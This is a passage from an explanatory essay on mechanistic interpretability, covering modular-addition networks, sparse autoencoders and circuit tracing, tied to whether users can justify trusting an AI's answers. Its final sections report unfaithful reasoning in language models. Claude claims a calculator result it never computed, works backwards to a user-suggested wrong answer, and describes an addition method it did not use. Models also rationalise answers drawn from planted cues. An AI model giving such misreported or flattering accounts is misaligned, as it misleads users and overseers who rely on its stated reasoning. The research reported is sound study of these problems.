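The right answer scores highest, but only by a little. With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, and a slight inaccuracy in the network could put it ahead. A second clock, whose hand moves five hours for every unit, widens the gap. The right answer, *c* = 2, scores 1 on this clock too, while *c* = 3 scores −0.87. When the two clocks' scores are added, *c* = 2 has a total of 2 and *c* = 3 has a total of 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now *c* = 0 and *c* = 4, with a total of 1 each.

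Nanda and colleagues found that their network uses five such clocks. Adding 1 to a number turns the clocks' hands by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps respectively, where 113 steps make a full turn. These step sizes are called frequencies. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990.

### Evidence from inside the network

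The first clue was that the network's weights and activations rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. When the team broke down the weights that encode the numbers into waves, they found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were more than negligible. The later parts of the network mainly use five of these. A sum of five cosine terms of the form in step 3 accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. In the main hidden layer, 433 of the 512 units closely follow a formula with only one frequency.

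A formula can fit well without describing what produces the answers, so the team also ran ablations, in which researchers remove or replace part of a network to see the effect. The table shows how each ablation changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024, and guessing at random would give about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
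|---|---|
| Replace the activations of the 433 units with the formulas | Rises 3%, with no effect on accuracy |
| Keep only the hidden layer's ten directions for the sines and cosines of the five frequencies | Falls 50% |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |
| Remove all other frequencies from the final scores | Falls 70% |

Removing the parts that the method doesn't use makes the network perform better, which suggests those parts are mostly noise. The team trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used the same method, but each had its own set of three or four frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31.

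This network is as distributed as Network A. The team assigned 44 units to frequency 14 alone, and no unit stands for the number 9 or for any particular sum. Yet people can state the procedure that the parameters carry out together in four steps that a student could follow, even though no single parameter has a meaning of its own. This bears on the argument against inferential justification, which was that no one can state a network's parameters as grounds for a claim. Distributed storage had seemed a good reason to believe that.

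Nanda's team showed that the hidden layer's activations contain the combined angles of step 2, but not how the units compute them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that this layer was still a black box. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the computation for a simpler network that adds the codes of the two numbers before they reach the hidden units. In the version they analyse mathematically, each unit squares its input. Squaring the sum of a wave for *a* and a wave for *b* gives their product, which the identities in step 2 need, but it also gives unwanted terms that make each unit's contribution noisy. Much of the noise cancels when the network adds these contributions, because the units' waves start at evenly spread points around the circle. He and colleagues prove that the units together approximately single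 out the right answer.

### Rival methods

Other networks seem to add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They call the previous method the Clock and describe a second one, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers on the clock face instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 sum to 2, and their midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock. The numbers 12 and 2 also sum to 2, and their midpoint lies towards 1 o'clock. Every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on the straight line through 1 and 7. Each answer has its own line, and the areas nearest to the lines look like slices of pizza, so the network can find the answer by identifying which slice the midpoint is in.

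The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock face, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint between 9 and 3. The method therefore can't distinguish these pairs using one clock face, though the first sums to 2 and the second to 12. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, and it needed three more to get every sum right.

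The same weakness let Zhong's team identify a network's method from its scores, since a Pizza network should be less confident when the two numbers are far apart. In the network they studied most closely, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Which method a network learned depended on its width and its use of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input in a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Only about a third of the team's one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the team did not work out what the others were doing.

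In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single strategy, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in an addition network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. At frequency 14 in Nanda's network, for example, the group includes answers that are wrong by 8 or 16. They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

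For a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock network that Zhong's team had published and found that the inputs to its hidden units form the same filled disc as those of a Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. They conclude that the Clock, as described, is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. If they are right, Nanda's team correctly identified the circles, the frequencies and the general form of the scores, but were wrong about how the network combines the two angles. So the outline of the method was fully recovered, but one of its steps is still in dispute.

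Whether two descriptions count as the same method also depends on how much detail they include. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that such a comparison is meaningful only after researchers fix a level of detail. For most purposes, two cooks who follow the same recipe with different knives have used the same method, but someone studying knife skills would say their methods differ.

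### Many explanations for one network

The dispute so far is about which of two or three descriptions fits best. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that a single network can have thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests and contradict one another. They trained a very small network on XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself. They found 85 circuits, which had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of simple logical operations such as AND and OR.

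They also tried the opposite approach, which starts from an algorithm and looks for units that behave like its variables, meaning that changing the units affects the output just as changing the variables would. The team tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each. When the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

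Part of the trouble is that the circuit test is too easy to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Each unit can do the job alone, so each passes as a complete explanation, and the two explanations are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. But if the first unit is forced to 0, the output still follows the input, which it would not do if that unit were the whole mechanism. More interventions can therefore rule out some rival explanations. They don't always leave only one, because the test that found the 159 matches already used interventions.

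Larger networks have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different but functionally interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), different but defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

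How much this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know what a network's answer is based on, in the way the doctor's diagnosis was based on the spots, needs to know which explanation is true, but several explanations are acceptable to someone who only wants a reason to believe the answer, as long as each describes a procedure that gets the answer right.

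### From a method to a reason

Suppose a user believes that 60 + 70 gives 17 modulo 113 because Nanda's network gave that answer. The recovered method can support her belief. The score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens at any of the five frequencies only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, that is, when *c* is the right answer. Following the method exactly therefore always gives the right answer. The user can do the steps herself with a calculator and have grounds for the claim, just as the doctor's colleague did.

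The counting rule that might describe Network A did not provide such grounds, since the number of 1s in a code has nothing to do with whether cats have legs. But turning a hand around a circle has the same structure as modular addition. Mathematicians can prove this without any data, and the proof is a reason to trust the procedure for addition. A reason to trust the procedure of a network that diagnoses measles would have to come from medicine.

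The recovered method does not by itself guarantee that the addition network's answers are correct, because the network follows the method only approximately. The five cosine terms leave 5% of the variation in its scores unexplained. If the unexplained part ever gave a wrong candidate the highest score, the network would answer incorrectly even though the method is correct. The user could rule this out by running the network on all 12,769 sums and checking each answer. But this would work equally well for a network that nobody understood, so the recovered method would have contributed nothing. It is also impractical when there are too many possible inputs.

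### Proofs of accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to avoid checking every input. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. The team found that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

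They then used this description to prove that a given network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Each proof combines a general mathematical argument with a calculation on the network's own weights. At one extreme, the calculation runs the network on every list, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. A shorter proof uses the fact that the networks treat each number in the list separately before blending the results. Any list of four numbers has simpler versions, also four numbers long, that keep its largest and last numbers and at most one of the others, with repeats filling the remaining places. If a network is right on all of these simpler lists, it must also be right on the original, so there are far fewer cases to check. The shortest proofs also rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

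| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for parts that barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof that checks only the simple lists is about four million times shorter than the full check, yet its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee falls quickly with still shorter proofs. Knowing more about the mechanism lets the team write shorter proofs, and at a given length the guarantee tends to be stronger for networks that match the description more closely. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee can therefore be used to measure how well someone understands a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends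 using such proofs to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity, which might also help to choose between rival explanations like those Méloux's team found.

The guarantee weakens because a description always leaves something out. In these networks, the leftover part of the attention pattern is tiny, but a proof has to allow for the largest error it could cause. When Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the most damaging way possible. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. If so, a researcher may understand a network as fully as possible and still be unable to prove much about it.

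These theorems also provide a different kind of support from the trigonometric argument. A proof that a network is right on at least 95% of lists doesn't let a user deduce that its answer for a particular list is right, which would take a guarantee of 100%. She has to reason that the network is usually right and that this is its answer, so her grounds are about the source, like the father's. But her premise is better than an ordinary track record because it covers every possible list, including those nobody has tried.

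### Larger networks

Researchers have since extended these proofs, though not very far. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied them to networks that learn group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. Its more detailed explanation of these networks gave a stronger guarantee without a longer proof.

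Until recently, someone had to write each proof by hand for a particular network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate this in principle. A crosscoder redescribes a network's activations at many layers as combinations of features, each meant to stand for one property. Once researchers have a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, they can apply it to any network that has a trained crosscoder.

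The recipe does not yet guarantee anything about a whole language model. The main experiments used a model with only 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, and the proofs gave a meaningful limit on the error only within single layers. Much of the difficulty arises when several features affect the same unit, because their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. The researchers reduced the problem by training the crosscoder so that one feature dominates each unit. In one layer, the dominant features alone then preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, up from 10%.

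Nanda's network was much easier to understand because it had a single task and the researchers knew the right answer to every possible input. The task is also periodic, so a standard mathematical tool for finding waves revealed most of the structure. Training penalised large weights, which gradually removed the memorised answers and made the general method easier to see. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a great deal of manual work. They could recognise the identities in step 2 because they were already in textbooks. If a network had found a regularity unknown to anyone, researchers would have no such formula to look for.

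## Millions of features found in a large language model

A language model deals with almost every subject people write about, so researchers need a way to search it without knowing what they will find. Since about 2023, many have tried to break its activations down into features, which are directions that each seem to represent one property or concept, such as a famous bridge or a bug in a computer program. This search relies on superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has units.

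### Three features in two units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses very small networks to show how this kind of storage works. Suppose a layer has only two units but must record whether a text contains a bridge, a joke or a date. The network can give each of the three its own arrow in a plane, with all the arrows of length 1 and 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the bridge, (−0.5, 0.87) for the joke and (−0.5, −0.87) for the date. The two numbers in each pair are the activations of the two units. If a text contains several of these things, the network adds their arrows.

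To read a feature back, the network multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's arrow and adds the results. If only the bridge is present, the reading for the bridge is 1, but the readings for the joke and the date are each −0.5, because their arrows point partly in the opposite direction to the bridge's. Many units already change negative numbers to zero, which removes this interference.

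| Present in the text | Activations | Readings for bridge, joke, date | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bridge and joke | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, each reads back at half strength, and with all three the arrows cancel out. So the scheme is useful only if the features rarely occur together. The alternative is to give the bridge and the joke a unit each and ignore dates, but this fails whenever a text contains a date. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, the alternative fails on 1% of them, while the triangle fails on only about 0.03%. If each appeared in half of all texts, both schemes would fail half the time.

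Elhage and colleagues found that training produces the same trade-off. They gave a network two units and five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so language is well suited to superposition. Larger layers also have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

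Superposition explains why single units are hard to interpret. In the triangle, the first unit responds to all three features, and the second is positive for jokes and negative for dates. Someone who examined the units one at a time would find none for jokes, even though the network has a direction for them. Ramsey and colleagues argued that a network with distributed storage has no separate part for each thing it stores. A direction could be such a part, since the network can read it separately and researchers can alter it. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

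### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Elhage's team chose the features themselves, but in a language model nobody knows in advance what the features are or how many exist. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the language model's activations without changing the model itself. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder has a direction for each feature. To rebuild the original activations, it multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds the results.

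Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = (squared distance between original and rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

Here each strength is measured along a direction of length 1, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. The activations for a joke, (−0.5, 0.87), show why this might reveal the right directions. An autoencoder that has the joke direction can rebuild them with one feature at strength 1. An autoencoder whose directions run along the axes needs one feature at 0.5 and another at 0.87, a total of 1.37. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second autoencoder incurs a larger penalty.

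The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder gives it strength *f*, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest when *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, that strength is 0.9. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths for each input.

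Training produces directions but doesn't name them. To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and the share of correct predictions is the label's score, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains. A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. Researchers can also test a feature by changing its strength, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes, and watching what the language model does.

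### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Until 2024, researchers did not know whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic had released that March. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original activations. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

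One feature activated most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Greek and Russian, and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The team had labeled the feature from texts that activated it, so fixing its strength was a separate check that it affected the output in a way that matched the label.

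Another feature was active on computer functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The team asked Claude for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and it correctly answered 2. When the team fixed the addition feature at five times its maximum, Claude answered 3 and wrote that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

Most of these features did not closely match any single unit. Of the features the team checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in the earlier layers.

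Steering experiments are weaker evidence of how a network normally works than they appear, and not only because ten times the maximum activation is far outside the normal range. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another problem, which Makelov and colleagues identified. For example, one unit might be active on texts about sport but have no effect on anything later in the network, while a second unit can change the answer but is always zero on ordinary texts. The diagonal direction between them tracks sport because the first unit does. Moving the activations along this direction also switches on the second unit, which changes the answer. The edit has opened a route that the network never uses by itself, but a researcher could conclude that this is how the network uses the concept of sport.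 A researcher could also wrongly conclude that a feature has no role, because removing it from one route may have no visible effect if another route does the same job.

### What the features leave out

The 65% figure means the reconstruction missed up to about a third of the variation in the activations. Gao and colleagues measured the practical effect of such a gap in OpenAI's GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. When they replaced GPT-4's activations in one layer with the reconstructed ones, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from the replacement with the damage from setting every activation to zero. Setting them all to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

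A larger autoencoder leaves a smaller error, but the curves Gao's team fitted to their results suggest that some error would remain at any size. They think the remaining error might be noise or some structure other than sparse features.

The autoencoder can miss recognisable concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton's team found features for only about 60% of them. In their data, an autoencoder would need roughly a billion working features to have one specifically for a concept that appeared once in a billion tokens. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of the full set, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had. A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of others. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for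 places in New York State would together pick out New York City. But anyone searching a list of features for an answer's premises would have to allow for a premise that the autoencoder had missed.

### Features that split, absorb one another or appear by chance

The features found also depend on the autoencoder's size. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. The number of strengths kept for each input matters too. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment that used data generated from 128 made-up features, so the researchers could count how many the autoencoder found. It recovered 98.4% of them when it kept the 20 largest strengths for each input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) cites a paper whose title reports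 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases where both apply. The loss function can encourage this. Suppose that the network has perpendicular directions of length 1 for Paris and France, and that it activates both whenever a text mentions Paris. Two separate features would add 2λ to the loss. One feature pointing along the sum of the two directions would add only about 1.41λ and reconstruct the activations equally well. The autoencoder may therefore learn a Paris feature that already includes France. Its France feature will then stay inactive when a text mentions Paris, so that inactivity is not evidence that the network ignored France.

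Some philosophers think that splitting is a problem only for people who expect a network to have one correct set of parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare networks with living things, which biologists study as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. This reply works well for the San Francisco example, since a text can be about both the city and one of its landmarks. It works less well for absorption, where the label "France" misdescribes when the feature is active.

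Good labels may also have little to do with what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. They scored the labels of 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest models, labels from the random copies scored about as well as labels from the trained originals. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that replaced each word's usual code with new random numbers every time the word appeared.

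Random weights can produce features that are easy to label because a word normally enters the network as the same numbers each time. The weights scramble those numbers without erasing them, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for the word "bridge". Heap's team found that features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. Features became less tied to particular words in the later layers of trained networks, but not in random ones. The team also cite contrary results, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones, and label scores distinguished trained from random language models with only one layer.

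The findings do not show that Claude's features are accidental. A feature for faulty code that responds to a division by zero in one program and a misspelt variable in another is tracking more than a word. But the active features of a random network can also have accurate labels, even though the network predicts text very badly. A list of accurately labelled features can therefore accompany an unreliable answer.

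### Practical tests and the defenders' replies

In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, tested whether features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not found in the training data. The features did worse than simple probes trained directly on the activations. In response, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, also found that classifiers built on features sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

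Features have also done poorly at steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test in which researchers edited a model's activations to make it answer in a chosen language. A method using a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5 on a measure that combined the right language with a relevant answer, while a method using features scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

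Defenders reply that these are the wrong tests, because an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody was looking for, while a probe finds only what a researcher has already thought of. Templeton and colleagues give the example of the Othello network, which researchers first searched for black and white pieces, although it represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent. They argue that using an autoencoder would have avoided the wrong assumption. But it might have missed the pieces altogether. In a report by Robert Aizi that they also cite, autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello network.

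The reply about discovery is a good one here, because someone who wants to know what an answer rests on usually has no list of candidates to test. The probes' better results show that features are not yet a dependable summary of what the network has recorded. They don't show that the features are unreal, because an autoencoder discards part of the activations and a probe can use all of them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers as the conference paper, says that it is reasonable to keep working on better autoencoders, as long as this isn't taken as evidence that the current ones are good.

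In 2026, researchers have paid more attention to what each experiment on features can establish. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for stronger evidence before anyone claims that a feature is part of a mechanism, such as tests that separate the effect of an edit from the effect of reconstruction errors, and tests of other routes to the same output. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to improve labels. Another approach is to train the language model itself to have only a few units active at a time, which may remove the need for an autoencoder. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), labels for the units of such a model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. Given the results with random networks, a high label score is encouraging but not conclusive evidence of what the units do.

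### From active features to reasons

Templeton's team came closest to finding the grounds for an answer when they asked Claude to complete a sentence with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which is Sacramento. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much this reduced Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the team Bryant played for.

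A list of the most active features would not have shown this. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten with the largest effects. The effects also depended on the question. When the sentence was about the Lakers' biggest rival, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The team admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. When they used a different wrong answer in place of "Albany", they sometimes found features that were only broadly related to trivia or geography.

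Even these five features do not make an argument, because they stand for concepts and an argument needs statements. If a doctor's notes contain only the words "child", "white spots" and "measles", a reader can't tell whether she diagnosed measles or ruled it out because there were no spots. Features are ambiguous in the same way. Templeton and colleagues found that questions about Claude's own state activated features for ghosts and for dangerous AI, but they warned against reading much into this. They suggest that a model might use its features for emotion to generate a denial that it has emotions. Williams and colleagues say it is an open question whether and how language models combine representations of concepts into representations of whole propositions. They add that even a network that represents a proposition doesn't believe it unless it also uses the proposition in an appropriate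 way.

Someone would also have to find out how the features combine. Switching off the Lakers feature shows that it affects the answer, but not whether it does so by activating the California feature. Circuit tracing partly shows how features combine by mapping such connections for a single answer. Superposition makes general rules harder to establish. In the triangle, a bridge reads as −0.5 of a joke, although bridges have nothing to do with jokes. A large network has many accidental connections of this sort between its features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard them as a central obstacle to moving from an explanation of one answer to a general account of how the model works.

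A user who had the statements and their connections would know how the network reached its answer, but she would still have to check whether the statements are true and whether they support the conclusion. When the addition feature was forced on in the multiplication experiment, for example, the active feature, the answer of 3 and the explanation all agreed, but the answer was wrong because the function multiplies. For the Bryant question, she can check in an encyclopedia that Bryant played for the Lakers, that the Lakers are based in Los Angeles, that Los Angeles is in California, and that the capital of California is Sacramento. She would know from the features what to look up, but her premises would come from the encyclopedia.

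In medicine, it would often be harder to justify a network's output by identifying the features behind it. If a diagnosis of measles depended on a feature for white spots inside the cheeks, a doctor could check the child's mouth and apply the rule she already knows. If it depended on a feature that no textbook connects with measles, she could confirm that the feature was active and even that it caused the output, but this would give her no reason to think the child had measles. She would first need evidence that children for whom the feature is active tend to have the disease.

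## A language model that adds 36 and 59 and says how it did so

A user can ask a language model how it reached its answer instead of searching it for features. The reply comes in full sentences, so it has the statements and connections that a list of features lacks. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared one such reply with what had happened inside the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it described the method taught in schools, although it had used a different one. It said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

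### Two paths to 95

The team used circuit tracing, which maps how the features that are active during one answer affect each other. They built a stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of most of its ordinary units. For each prompt, they added error terms to make up the difference between the stand-in and the real model. They then drew a graph of which features strengthen or weaken which others, removed the less important connections and manually grouped features with similar meanings. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

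The team also prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas and "capital" led to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model had identified the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

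The graph for 36 + 59 had two main parallel paths. The first estimated the sum's rough size, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The second used only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the last digit leaves only 95. This method doesn't need to carry the 1, because the first path estimates the whole sum.

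The last-digit feature was also active in texts without explicit sums. In one list of citations, the model had to supply the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared, which meant adding 36 to 1959. The team swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The team also traced the 95 in the conversation where Claude then explained its method, and found the same features. They suggest that the explanation was wrong because the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training texts, and nothing required those explanations to match the method of adding that training happened to produce.

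Circuit tracing gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even for these, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. Claude might also have done something like carrying the one in a part of the computation that the graph doesn't show, but the two paths are enough to explain the answer.

### Good reasons that did not produce the answer

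Claude's explanation raises three separate questions: whether the stated reasoning is valid, whether that reasoning produced the answer, and, if it didn't, whether that matters to someone who can check the reasoning herself.

The reasoning is valid, but as far as anyone can tell it did not produce the answer. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether 36 + 59 is 95, because she can check the steps herself. A faithful account would have been less useful to her. The school method works for any two numbers, but to rely on the model's actual method she would need to know that its rough estimates are always close enough.

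The mismatch does matter if a user wants to know how well Claude adds in general. Someone who carries digits can add numbers of any length by repeating the same step. If she took the explanation as a description of Claude's method, she might expect it to add twelve-digit numbers just as well. But the method in the graph depends on estimates and memorised combinations, so its success with two-digit numbers is weak evidence that it would work on longer ones.

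The mismatch also matters when she can't check a step. Lindsey and colleagues traced three pieces of reasoning that Claude wrote before answering. Two of the problems required the cosine of 23423, which Claude can't compute directly.

| What Claude wrote | Is the step correct? | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 is 0.8 | Yes | It worked out the square root of 64 |
| A value for the cosine, supposedly from a calculator | No, since it had no calculator | No sign of a calculation |
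| The cosine is 0.8, after the user suggested a final answer of 4 | No, the cosine is about 0.755 | It worked backwards from 4, knowing that it would next multiply by 5 |

In the last case, changing the user's suggestion changed the reasoning, which always ended at the suggested answer. In the square-root problem, Claude reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. The written steps look equally competent in both cases. A user with a calculator can find the error in the cosine without knowing where the 0.8 came from. Otherwise, she has no good reason to trust the number unless the model really calculated it. Her grounds for accepting that step then depend on its source, even though the text around it reads like an argument.

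Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs on the right and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. This time the explanation matched the graph. Features for preeclampsia were active before Claude had written the word, and they led to the features for visual symptoms. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. The team chose a textbook case, and they warn that the result does not show that doctors can rely on the model without expert supervision.

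### Reasons left out

A correct proof is still correct if its author leaves out how she found it, but in most reasoning about the world, the writer may leave out a fact that undermines the conclusion. If a doctor reports the white spots but not that the child has just drunk some milk, she misleads her colleague even though everything she says is true. So even a reader who can check every stated reason needs some assurance that the writer has not left out anything important.

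Researchers test for omissions by planting a reason in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In one 2023 test by Miles Turpin and colleagues, the right option was (A) in every worked example. Models then tended to choose (A) for the new question too and defended it with reasoning that did not mention the pattern. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the result as models rationalising answers derived from superficial cues.

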